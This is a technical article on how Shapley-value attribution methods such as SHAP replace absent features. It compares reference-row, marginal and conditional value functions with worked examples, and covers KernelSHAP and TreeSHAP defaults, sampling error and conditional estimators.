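# Marginal and conditional feature replacement in Shapley explanations of model predictions

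## How attribution methods leave a feature out of a prediction

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a predictive model by giving each input a share of it. For example, a bank's model might predict a loan applicant's risk of default from ten facts, including income, existing debt and years in work. An attribution for one applicant could then assign 12 percentage points of that risk to debt and −5 to income. One leading method computes these shares using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it.

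To find how much debt contributed to a prediction, an attribution method has to compare that prediction with one made without debt. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the SHAP method, notes that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values. If such a model takes ten inputs, it cannot run on only six. An attribution method therefore fills in the missing inputs with other values, and different choices of values can give different attributions for the same model and applicant.

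An attribution method has to remove features in groups, because removing them one at a time can make features that matter look irrelevant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, show this with the expression 1 OR 1. Hiding either value alone leaves the result at 1, so both values look irrelevant, although together they determine the result. The problem also occurs in real data. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, examined a classifier that predicts whether a person has a high income. For more than half of 19,537 people, changing any single feature had no influence on the outcome.

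### The Shapley value

Write f for the model and x for the explained input, the row whose prediction needs explaining. A coalition S is a set of features that keep their values from x, while the others are absent. The value function v assigns a number v(S) to every coalition: the model's output when only the features in S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in v when i joins, taken over all orders in which the n features can join:

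φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], with the sum over all coalitions S that lack i.

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. The features before i can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after it in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, so this happens in |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! of the n! possible orders.

Suppose a model scores applicants from 0 to 100 on income and debt alone, and take these values of v as given:

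| Known features | v(S) |
| --- | --- |
| none | 40 |
| income | 60 |
| debt | 50 |
| income and debt | 90 |

If income joins first, it adds 20, raising the score from 40 to 60, and debt then adds 30. If debt joins first, it adds 10 and income then adds 40. Income's Shapley value is the average of 20 and 40, which is 30. Debt's is the average of 30 and 10, which is 20. The two values sum to 50, the full change in the score from 40 to 90.

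The arithmetic is easy once the table exists. With ten features, the table has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries. The model directly gives only one of them, v(N) = f(x), where N is the set of all features, so the other 1,023 require a replacement rule.

### What the axioms constrain

The usual case for the Shapley value is that no other way of dividing the total has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty coalition.
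- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then i and j receive equal attributions.
- Dummy: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then i receives zero.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two value functions are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions.

Lloyd Shapley proved the uniqueness result in 1953, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) give a short version of the argument in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. In a game that assigns 1 to any coalition containing all of some group T and 0 to every other coalition, the dummy axiom gives zero to features outside T, and symmetry and efficiency split the 1 equally among the features in T. Every value function, after subtracting v(∅), is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its attributions. The loan table splits into 20 points for knowing income, 10 for knowing debt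 and a further 20 for knowing both. Dividing the last 20 equally again gives 30 for income and 20 for debt.

All four conditions are stated in terms of the value function v, without reference to the model f, and much of the dispute over Shapley explanations comes from this gap. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that a property of one function need not carry over to the other.

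The dummy axiom shows why this matters. Someone auditing a loan model would like it to guarantee that a feature gets no credit if changing it, with all the others held fixed, never changes the output of f. But the axiom guarantees zero credit only for a feature that never changes v. A feature the model never uses meets that condition under some replacement rules but can fail it under others, because its value may carry information about features the model does use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this distinction between f and v to explain why Shapley values can seem to break the axiom even though it always holds for v.

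Symmetry has the same gap. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂, which treats its inputs alike, and let the features be independent, each equal to 1 or 2. The first equals 2 in 90% of rows and the second in 10%. When the explained input is (2, 2) and averages replace absent features, the attributions are 0.1 and 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi count cases like this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues reply that the value further from its average did more to move the prediction away from the average prediction, and that v is asymmetric here even though f is symmetric. The reply seems right for any attribution that starts from an average. It also means that a reader cannot assume that features the model treats alike will receive equal attributions.

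Lundberg and Lee prove uniqueness from a slightly different list of properties, but their theorem has the same condition: it holds for a given mapping from coalitions to model inputs, so someone must first decide what replaces the absent features. Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result meaningless because many mappings are possible. That is a little strong, since the theorem still rules out other ways of averaging once v is fixed, though it doesn't help in choosing v.

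### Three replacement rules

The simplest rule takes the absent values from a single reference row r, often called a baseline, such as a typical applicant:

v(S) = f(x_S, r_absent)

Here x_S stands for the values that the features in S have in the explained input. The marginal rule uses many rows. It draws the absent features from background data regardless of the features kept, and averages the model's outputs:

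v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_absent)]

The conditional rule averages over the values that the absent features take when the kept ones have the values in x:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

To leave out the loan amount of an applicant with a very high income, the marginal rule combines that income with the loan amounts of all applicants in the background data, including the poorest. The conditional rule uses only the loan amounts of applicants with such an income.

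For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3x₂, where the two features always have the same value in the data, either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The explained input is (1, 1) and the reference row is (0, 0).

| | Reference row | Marginal | Conditional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v(∅) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| v({1}) | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| v({2}) | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| v({1, 2}) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution of x₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
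| Attribution of x₂ | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

When only x₁ is known, the marginal rule gives x₂ its overall average of 0.5, so v({1}) = 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. Under the conditional rule, x₁ = 1 implies x₂ = 1, so v({1}) is already 4. The marginal and conditional attributions add up to the same total, f(x) minus the average prediction, and differ only in how they divide it between the features. This holds for any model when both rules use the same data. The reference-row and marginal columns also depend on the model's outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in these data.

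If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional rules are equivalent, because the kept values carry no information about the absent ones. Chen, Janizek and colleagues confirm this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) by simulating three independent features and a linear model with weights 1, 2 and 3. Both rules give attributions of 1, 2 and 3 for the input (1, 1, 1). If features are dependent, the attributions can differ but do not have to. In the earlier example with two perfectly correlated features, changing the weight of 3 to 1 gives each feature 0.5 under either rule. Sarpong and Commey therefore overstate the matter when they write that the two rules yield different Shapley values whenever features are dependent.

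The marginal rule is also called "interventional" and the conditional rule "observational". Janzing and colleagues took these terms from the study of causality, where setting a variable by hand breaks its link with other variables but observing it does not. Here the intervention changes only the numbers that go into the model, so it requires no claim about what would happen if an applicant's real income changed. Other papers use "off-manifold" for values computed with the marginal rule and "on-manifold" for those computed with the conditional rule. The manifold is the region of input space where real data lie, and the marginal rule can produce inputs outside it.

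The terms "conditional" and "marginal" can be misread. Chen and colleagues call both rules "conditional expectations", one interventional and one observational, so the word "conditional" alone does not identify the rule in their paper. Game theorists call the difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) a "marginal contribution" regardless of which rule produced v.

### How SHAP came to have two definitions

In 2009, Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoided replacement values by retraining the classifier on each subset of features. Retraining requires the original training data and learning algorithm, and a separate run for every subset. It also explains a family of models, although the user asked about only one. In their 2010 paper, they kept the original model and averaged its output over all possible values of the absent features, treating each combination as equally likely. For 1 OR 1, this gives v(∅) = 3/4 and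 a value of 1 for every other subset, so each input receives 1/8, whereas hiding one input at a time gives each zero.

*Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) defines the value of a coalition as a conditional expectation but restricts its algorithm to distributions with independent features, a step later repeated in SHAP. The algorithm combines values from the explained input with values from randomly drawn rows, as the marginal rule does.

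Datta and colleagues deliberately break the correlations between inputs. Their example is a moving company whose hiring system receives both gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated in the data. To find out which one the system uses, an analyst replaces gender with a random value and checks whether hiring decisions change. If the system uses only lifting ability, the decisions stay the same and the influence of gender is zero. The distinction matters legally because an employer may be able to defend selecting for strength as a business necessity. Their value function measures how much the outcome changes when a set of inputs is randomized, whereas the usual one measures the change when a set becomes known. Both give the same Shapley values after averaging over all orders. They also allow inputs to be replaced with fixed values from a reference row, for questions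 such as why one person's result differs from another's.

Before introducing SHAP, Lundberg and Lee presented their 2016 paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, as an extension of Štrumbelj's method. In 2017 they defined SHAP values as the Shapley values of the conditional expectation, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Because that quantity is hard to compute, they simplified it in two steps. Assuming independent features, they replaced the conditional expectation with the marginal one. Assuming a linear model as well, they replaced the average of the outputs with a single output, computed with each absent feature set to its mean. Each step is exact when its assumptions hold. With correlated features and a nonlinear model, the three expressions are generally different value functions, and each could arguably be called SHAP.

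Some later researchers treated the marginal computation as a defect and built better estimates of the conditional expectation. Janzing and colleagues objected that this was a mistake, because the marginal computation, supposedly an approximation, was the right quantity and the conditional definition was wrong. Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, hold that neither rule is right in general and that the choice depends on whether an attribution should reflect the model or the data.

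The software also uses more than one rule. According to Sarpong and Commey, KernelSHAP, the version for arbitrary models, uses the marginal rule by default. TreeSHAP, the version for models built from decision trees, offers the marginal rule and a "path-dependent" alternative that estimates conditional expectations from the way the training data passed through the trees. The assumptions behind the tree method were unclear enough that Sundararajan and Najmi emailed Lundberg, who answered that the method implicitly assumes the feature distribution that the tree itself generates. Two analysts can therefore correctly compute different SHAP values for the same prediction of the same model.

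## Replacing features with a reference row or with values from other rows

An analyst can compute the marginal value function with nothing more than the model and a table of rows:

1. Choose N rows as background data.
2. Choose a coalition S and copy its features' values from the explained input into every background row. The results are spliced rows, which join values from two different rows.
3. Run the model on the N spliced rows and average the outputs. This average is v(S).
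4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every coalition, then put the values of v into the Shapley formula.

With N = 1, this is the reference-row rule.

Suppose the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the explained input is (2, 2) and the background rows are (0, 4) and (4, 0). To find v({1}), the analyst copies x₁ = 2 into both rows, which gives (2, 4) and (2, 0). The model returns 8 and 0 for these rows, and v({1}) is their average, 4. The table compares this background with four alternatives.

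| | Both rows | (0, 4) alone | (4, 0) alone | Mean row (2, 2) | Each column drawn separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v(∅) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| v({1}) | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| v({2}) | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| v({1, 2}) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution of x₁ | 2 | 6 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution of x₂ | 2 | −2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

With (0, 4) as the reference, raising x₁ from 0 to 2 adds 8 if x₂ is still 4 and 4 if x₂ has already been lowered to 2, so x₁ receives the average, 6. Lowering x₂ from 4 to 2 changes nothing if x₁ is still 0 but subtracts 4 if x₁ is already 2, so x₂ receives −2. With (4, 0) as the reference, x₁ receives −2 and x₂ receives 6. Averaging over the two references gives each feature 2.

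The mean of the two rows happens to equal the explained input, (2, 2), so every spliced row is also (2, 2) and the prediction stays the same when a feature joins the coalition. The model predicts 4 for this mean row, although it predicts 0 for each of the two original rows.

Drawing each feature from its own column produces four equally likely rows: the original two plus (0, 0) and (4, 4). The attributions are (2, 2) relative to (0, 0) and (−6, −6) relative to (4, 4), where the model predicts 16. The average attributions over all four rows are (0, 0). These zeros result from large effects that cancel, whereas replacing features with values from the mean row does not change the prediction.

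### An average over single references

In the example, the attributions for both rows together equal the average of the attributions for each row alone. This holds for any model and any background data. For each coalition, v(S) is the average of f(x_S, r_absent) over the background rows r. By linearity, the Shapley values of an average of value functions are the average of their Shapley values:

φ_i = (1/N) Σ φ_i(r), with the sum over the background rows r.

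*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) and *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) prove this result. Sundararajan and Najmi call φ_i(r) Baseline Shapley and call its average over randomly drawn references Random Baseline Shapley.

A feature the model doesn't use receives zero attribution relative to every reference row. The marginal rule averages these attributions, so it also gives the feature zero. The conditional rule can give an unused feature a nonzero attribution, so, as Merrick and Taly point out, it cannot be an average of single-reference attributions.

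Sundararajan and Najmi also prove a uniqueness theorem for Baseline Shapley that concerns the model f, whereas the classical theorem concerns only v. It requires efficiency, linearity, dummy and symmetry, but symmetry applies to two features only when they have equal values in the explained input and equal values in the reference. It also requires that changing a feature's units, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change its attribution, and that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature's value does not lower its attribution.

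Integrated Gradients also uses a reference row. It adds up the model's gradient along a straight line from the reference to the explained input. It fails the condition about raising a feature's value, and its results can differ from those of Baseline Shapley. For f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)³, explained input (5, 1) and reference (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, in proportion to their values, while Baseline Shapley gives them 170 and 46. The theorem takes the reference as given, so an analyst still has to choose one.

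### One reference row or many

A feature that has the same value in the reference row as in the explained input gets an attribution of zero, because replacing it changes nothing. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using this to explain why a bank turned down an applicant. If the reference row has the applicant's own age, the explanation attributes none of the difference in predictions to age and instead attributes it to things the applicant can change, such as education. This property can also mislead an analyst who uses a typical applicant as the reference, because any feature on which the explained applicant is also typical gets zero, even if the model relies on it heavily.

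When no single row is a compelling choice, they suggest averaging over many. Using the mean row instead requires only one model run per coalition. This gives the same result as averaging for linear models, but the product example shows that it can fail badly for others. The 2017 version of DeepSHAP, a method for neural networks, used the mean input as its only reference. Chen, Lundberg and Lee therefore corrected it to average over many references.

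Averaging can also hide a strong effect. Merrick and Taly trained a model to predict hourly bike rentals from five features and explained a prediction of 210 rentals. Relative to the whole dataset, the attribution was 47 rentals for temperature and only 3 for hour of day. But relative to more than 60% of the individual reference rows, hour had the largest attribution in absolute value. Its attributions were spread widely on both sides of zero, so they nearly cancelled when averaged. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread of the single-reference attributions before relying on the average. This needs no further model runs if the analyst computed those attributions separately.

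### Which population to compare with

Since the attributions divide the gap between the explained prediction and the average prediction for the background data, changing the background changes what they divide. Merrick and Taly illustrate this with a high-income borrower whose predicted risk of default was 0.28, in a setting where the lender would accept 15% of applications. They computed the attributions once relative to all applicants and once relative to accepted ones:

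| | All applicants | Accepted applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average predicted risk | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The last three features seem not to matter when this borrower is compared with all applicants. But 85% of those applicants were also rejected, so most of the comparisons have little to do with why this borrower was rejected and others were approved. Merrick and Taly draw on psychology research showing that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. For example, a student who asks why an essay got a B+ wants it compared with essays that got an A−. On this view, the person asking for the explanation should choose the references.

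Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained a neural network's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within fifteen years. When they compared him with the general population, his age and sex received much of the credit. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more, because his activity stood out among older people, who are less active than the general population. To choose the comparison group automatically, they cluster people by traits that patients cannot change, such as age and sex, and compare each person with the nearest cluster.

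They tested this choice by hiding the features with the largest attributions and measuring how much the predictions changed. References from the cluster performed much better than references from the general population. However, they hid each feature by setting it to the average for older men, which favours attributions computed relative to older men. The result supports using the cluster for comparisons among older men but does not show that it is the better reference for every purpose.

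Replacement is still marginal when the references are selected by age and sex, because the absent values come from the same group of older men for every coalition. Under the conditional rule, the distribution of the absent values would depend on the coalition.

An analyst can also keep a broad background and group the references afterwards. Merrick and Taly clustered references by the attributions they produced for a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The person they examined had a high level of education but a low prediction. Capital gains received an average attribution of only −0.03. But capital gains received −0.70 relative to one cluster, which held 4.4% of the references and had an average prediction of 0.99, and education received −0.47 relative to another, which held 2.1%. More than half of the references fell into a cluster that resembled the explained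 person and gave attributions close to zero.

Drawing every value uniformly from its range, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko did in 2010, distorts the attribution in this case. Over 90% of people in the data have no capital gains, but a number drawn uniformly is almost never exactly zero. Nearly every reference row therefore has capital gains, and the average attribution for capital gains becomes −0.79.

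### Whole rows or separate columns

In the procedure above, all the absent values in a spliced row come from the same background row, so they keep their relationships with one another. Datta and colleagues instead draw each absent feature's value separately from its own column. The two approaches give the same result when only one feature is absent, but can differ when two or more are. In the product example, they differ only in v(∅), which is 0 with whole rows and 4 with separate columns.

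Merrick and Taly work through a version of the moving-company example. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. The model recommends only men who lift well, and the explained applicant is one of them. With whole rows, the average recommendation score is 0.5, being male receives 0.05, and lifting receives 0.45. Being male receives little because 90% of the background rows also describe men, so replacing that value rarely changes the outcome.

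When values are drawn separately for each column, women who lift well make up 5% of the references, although the data contains none. Men who lift well drop to 45% of the references, which lowers the average score to 0.45. The attributions become 0.075 for gender and 0.475 for lifting. The differences were also small in the bike-rental model, where temperature received 47 with whole rows and 50 with separate columns.

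Whole rows seem the better default because they are no harder to use and the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction for real rows. With either approach, the replacement values may not fit the kept ones, and a later section covers the harm this can do.

### How many background rows

Because a marginal attribution is an average over references, its sampling error follows from the ordinary formula for an average. Merrick and Taly give this 95% confidence interval:

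φ_i ± 1.96 × SD / √N

SD is the standard deviation of the N single-reference attributions. If there are too many features to evaluate every order, the analyst can also sample orders. If new orders are drawn independently for each reference, the same formula covers the error from sampling both references and orders.

In the bike-rental example, 100 random references gave an interval from −36 to 15 for the attribution to hour of day, so even its sign was uncertain. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1. The figures for 100 references imply a standard deviation of about 130 rentals. At that standard deviation, 1,000 references would give an interval of about ±8, and narrowing it to ±5 would take about 2,600.

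This error arises only when the background rows represent a larger population. If someone wants to compare an applicant with the 100 people a branch approved last year, using all 100 of their rows leaves no sampling error.

Software may also use fewer rows than the analyst supplies. According to SHAP's documentation, the shap package's standard component for replacing tabular features has a default limit of 100 background rows and takes a random subsample of anything larger. A contributor to the package, CloseChoice (2024), in *improve transparency concerning background samples*, proposed a warning with instructions for raising the limit by explicitly creating the component with a larger value of `max_samples`. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list a message about subsampling among the changes in version 0.52.0, released in May 2026. The package logs this message at the "info" level, which Python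 hides by default, so an analyst who passes in 10,000 rows could easily miss that the attributions come from only 100 of them.

### KernelSHAP

Going through every coalition takes N × 2ⁿ model runs. With 30 features and 100 background rows, that is about 107 billion. KernelSHAP reduces the number by evaluating a sample of coalitions and fitting a weighted linear regression to the results. Each coalition is one data point. The outcome is v(S), and the predictors are n indicators that record whether each feature is in S. A coalition of s features gets the weight

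(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The regression must match v(∅) and v(N) exactly. If it includes every coalition, its coefficients are the Shapley values.

The product example with both background rows shows this. Since v(∅) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = 4, the two coefficients must add up to 4. The other two coalitions each have a value of 4 and equal weight, so the regression fits both coefficients as closely to 4 as that sum allows. The best fit is 2 for each, as before.

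By default, SHAP sets the number of samples to 2n + 2,048 for each explained input, where n is the number of features. Its documentation describes this as the number of times to re-evaluate the model, which understates the number of model runs. According to Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, which documents the same setting, the number counts subsets of features, and each subset needs a model output for every background row. With 30 features and 100 background rows, the default comes to 210,800 model runs per explained input. With 11 features or fewer, the default covers every subset, so only the choice of background rows can cause sampling error. The R package kernelshap computes exact values for up to 8 features by default and uses 200 background rows.

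Another default can change the attributions. Since version 0.47, SHAP's KernelSHAP has selected ten top features for each explanation before the final regression. With 30 features, at least 20 therefore receive zero, even if their Shapley values are not zero. The attributions still have to add up to the full difference, so the selected features receive what the others would have received. A zero therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. The `l1_reg` setting controls this step, and Seldon says that 0 or False turns it off in its own version.

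For large problems, SHAP's documentation suggests using a single reference value or summarizing the background with k-means, which replaces each group of similar rows with a row near its centre. The k-means summary saves many model runs, but it brings back some of the error caused by using the mean row when the model is nonlinear within a group. A random sample of real rows avoids that bias but adds a sampling error, which the analyst can measure.

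### Interventional TreeSHAP

For models built from decision trees, interventional TreeSHAP computes the marginal attributions exactly for the chosen background rows, without enumerating the coalitions. It takes one reference row r at a time and follows r and the explained input x down each tree together. When x and r take the same branch at a split, the algorithm follows that branch, since every row spliced from them takes it too. When they take different branches, the algorithm explores both and records that one requires the feature's value from x and the other requires it from r. If the same feature comes up again further down, the algorithm takes its value from the row already recorded.

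At each leaf, the algorithm has a set A of features that must come from x and a set B that must come from r. A coalition reaches the leaf only if it contains all of A and none of B. Write a and b for the sizes of the two sets and w for the leaf's value. A feature in A makes the leaf reachable if it joins after the rest of A and before all of B, so it receives

w × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!

A feature in B makes the leaf unreachable if it joins after all of A and before the rest of B, so it receives

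−w × a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

Adding these amounts over the leaves gives the attributions.

For example, suppose a tree gives low-income applicants a score of 20. It gives high-income applicants 90 if their debt is low and 60 if it is high. The applicant whose score we are explaining has high income and low debt, and the reference has low income and high debt.

| Leaf value | Must come from x | Must come from r | Income receives | Debt receives |
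| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | none | income | −20 | 0 |
| 60 | income | debt | 30 | −30 |
| 90 | income, debt | none | 45 | 45 |
| Total | | | 55 | 15 |

The totals add up to 70, the difference between the applicant's score of 90 and the reference's score of 20.

The algorithm visits each leaf at most once per background row. For 500 trees with 32 leaves each and 100 background rows, that is at most 1.6 million leaf visits per explained input, however many features the model has. Running time grows in proportion to the number of background rows, and SHAP's documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000. The algorithm was already in wide use when *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) set out to give the first complete proof that it works.

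In the current version of shap, the tree explainer uses the interventional method if the user supplies background data, and otherwise the path-dependent method described in the next section. Omitting the background data therefore changes the value function. Another package, shapiq, uses the path-dependent method by default. The choice of method also limits which outputs an analyst can explain. For binary classifiers from XGBoost, a popular library for tree models, shap explains log-odds by default and can explain probabilities only with the interventional method.

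### Confidence intervals for importance summaries

Analysts often rank features by the average absolute value of their attributions over many explained inputs. Sampling errors do not cancel in this average. If a feature's true attribution is zero for some input, any sampling error adds a positive amount. Merrick and Taly's interval applies to one attribution at a time and does not correct this bias.

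Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct confidence intervals for the mean absolute and mean squared marginal attribution. They want to measure importance in the population, so they use the true regression function, E[Y | X], the expected outcome given the features, instead of a particular trained model. A trained model only estimates that function, so a summary computed directly from the model contains the model's errors. For flexible models, these errors shrink too slowly as the data grow for an ordinary confidence interval to be valid.

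Their estimator adds correction terms for errors in the estimated regression function and in the estimated attributions. It averages over pairs of rows, using one row as the input to explain and the other as the reference. For the mean square, they prove that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, which justifies the usual interval. The absolute value has a corner at zero, so they replace it with a smooth curve that approaches the absolute value as the sample grows. They choose the rate of approach to keep the interval valid.

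The proofs assume that any spliced row could also occur as a real row. The data in the product example violate this assumption, since splicing (0, 4) with (4, 0) can produce (0, 0), which never occurs. The intervals are also unsuitable for auditing a particular model, because a feature can matter in the population even if the model does not use it.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, study a different kind of uncertainty. They keep a tree's structure fixed and calculate how far its attributions could move if a few more training cases, with unknown labels, were added to its leaves. For example, a leaf with 20 positive cases out of 60 predicts 1/3, and one more case of unknown class could change that to anything from 20/61 to 21/61. Each marginal attribution is a weighted sum of leaf values, and the weights do not depend on those values, which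 lets the researchers compute its range efficiently. These ranges measure sensitivity to the training data. They are not confidence intervals, and they do not include the error from sampling background rows.

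## Replacing features with values that fit the ones kept

An analyst can estimate the conditional value function by exact matching if the features take few distinct values and there is plenty of data. For each coalition S, the analyst selects the background rows that match the explained input on every feature in S and averages the model's predictions for them. Unlike the marginal procedure, exact matching never creates a row by combining the input's values with those of a background row.

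With continuous features, exact matching breaks down. Suppose no other row contains any of the explained row's values. Once a single feature is kept, the only matching row is the explained row itself, so v(S) = f(x) for every coalition except the empty one. Whichever feature joins first moves v all the way from the average prediction to f(x), and the rest add nothing. Each of the n features comes first in 1/n of the orders, so whatever the model does, each feature receives

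φ_i = (f(x) − average prediction) / n

Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of diabetes progression to data on 442 patients. The model gave body mass index a large weight and sex a weight of zero. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, exact matching gave both features the same attribution. They also tried counting a row as a match if it was within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the explained input on each kept feature. This reduced the sensitivity to noise, but the attributions changed with the tolerance, and it was unclear how much tolerance to allow.

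Practical estimators therefore need further assumptions. Some generate plausible values for the absent features and run the model on the completed rows. Others predict the model's output directly from the kept features.

### Assuming a distribution

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, keep KernelSHAP's regression but change where the absent values come from. Their simplest estimator assumes that the rows follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Write A for the set of absent features. Given the kept values x_S, the absent values also follow a normal distribution, with

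mean = μ_A + Σ_AS Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

covariance = Σ_AA − Σ_AS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SA

Here Σ_AS contains the covariances between absent and kept features, and the other blocks follow the same pattern. The analyst estimates μ and Σ from the training data, draws many sets of absent values, combines each set with x_S and averages the model's outputs.

For example, suppose income and debt each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For an applicant with an income of 2, debt has a conditional mean of 1.6 and a conditional variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The marginal rule would still draw debt with mean 0 and variance 1, so most draws would be too low for that income.

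The formulas make the conditional mean of the absent values a linear function of the kept values, and they give the absent values the same spread whatever the kept values are. Real data often violate both conditions. If the rows form two separate clusters, the estimator can draw values in the empty space between them. It can also draw impossible values, such as a negative income, and it cannot handle categories unless the analyst first turns them into numbers.

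A Gaussian copula avoids some of these problems by modelling the dependence between features separately from the distribution of each one:

1. Convert each value to its percentile within its column, then to the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution. A value at the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96.
2. Apply the Gaussian formulas to the converted data and draw the absent features.
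3. Convert the draws back to percentiles, and then to the values at those percentiles in the original columns.

This procedure can handle skewed features and doesn't produce negative incomes if the data contain none, but it still assumes a particular kind of dependence. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) explains that a Gaussian copula can represent only symmetric dependence and makes joint extremes too rare. If two share prices are loosely related in ordinary times but crash together, the copula will draw too few crashes in one price when the other has crashed. More flexible "vine" copulas build up the dependence from pairs of features, but are more complicated to fit.

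### Weighting similar rows

Aas and colleagues also propose an estimator that assumes no particular distribution. It uses real values for the absent features, as the marginal rule does, but gives more weight to background rows whose kept features resemble those of the explained input. For a background row r, the distance is

D = √[ (x_S − r_S)ᵀ Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − r_S) / |S| ]

and the weight is w(r) = exp(−D² / 2σ²). The value function is then a weighted average:

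v(S) = Σ w(r) f(x_S, r_absent) / Σ w(r), with both sums over the background rows r.

The bandwidth σ determines how quickly the weights fall with distance. With one kept feature, D is the distance in standard deviations. At σ = 0.1, a row 0.1 standard deviations away gets a weight of 0.61, a row 0.2 away gets 0.14, and a row 0.3 away gets 0.01. To save model runs, the analyst can use only the heaviest rows that together make up 90% of the total weight.

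When the bandwidth σ is small, the estimate relies on a few close rows and is noisy. As σ grows, the estimate draws on rows that do not fit the kept values and approaches the marginal value function. Aas and colleagues choose σ with a corrected version of the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes flexibility. In principle, this requires a separate search for every coalition and explained input. Aas and colleagues found that using one bandwidth for all coalitions of the same size worked about as well, and they also tested a fixed value of 0.1.

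The method works poorly when many features are kept, because few rows are close on all of them. For an input at the centre of normally distributed data, about 24% of rows lie within 0.3 standard deviations on any one feature. If five independent features are kept, only about 0.07% of rows are that close on all five, which is one or two rows out of 2,000. Aas and colleagues therefore suggest a combined estimator, which weights similar rows when up to three features are kept and uses the Gaussian or copula method when more are kept.

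Conditional inference trees offer another way to find similar rows. Given a coalition, the analyst fits a tree that splits the training rows on the kept features, to separate rows whose absent features have different values. The analyst then takes replacement values from the rows in the same leaf as the explained input. Trees can handle categorical features, but every coalition needs its own tree.

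### Training a generative model

A variational autoencoder is a pair of neural networks that learns to represent each row as a short code. The encoder turns a row into a distribution over codes, and the decoder turns a code back into a distribution over rows. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) add a second encoder that receives only the kept features. They train it to give codes similar to those the first encoder gives for the full row. To estimate v(S), they pass x_S to this second encoder, draw a code, decode it to obtain plausible values for the absent features, run the model, and average its output over many draws.

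The same networks work for every coalition and for any predictive model that uses the same data. However, they need enough data and training to learn a very large number of conditional distributions, and the attributions don't show whether the networks have learned them. *RKHS-SHAP* (Chau, Hu and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that estimators of this kind, as well as the Gaussian and copula ones, can generate rows outside the observed data. A conditional estimator may therefore still give the model unrealistic inputs.

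### Predicting v(S) directly

An analyst can also estimate v(S) without generating any rows. The analyst can run the model once on each training row, then fit a regression to predict the model's outputs from the features in S. The regression's prediction at x_S estimates v(S), because the conditional expectation of f(X) given X_S is the prediction of f(X) from X_S with the smallest mean squared error.

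This approach runs the model only on real rows. The regression must be flexible enough to capture how the model's average output varies with the kept features, and the analyst must refit it for each new predictive model.

Fitting a separate regression for each coalition takes 2ⁿ − 2 fits for n features. A surrogate model covers all coalitions with one fit because its inputs are the kept values and indicators of which features are absent. The training data then need a copy of each row for every coalition. Olsen and colleagues calculate that 1,000 rows become 254,000 with 8 features and about 65.5 million with 16. Frye and colleagues avoid storing these copies by training a neural network on coalitions drawn at random during training.

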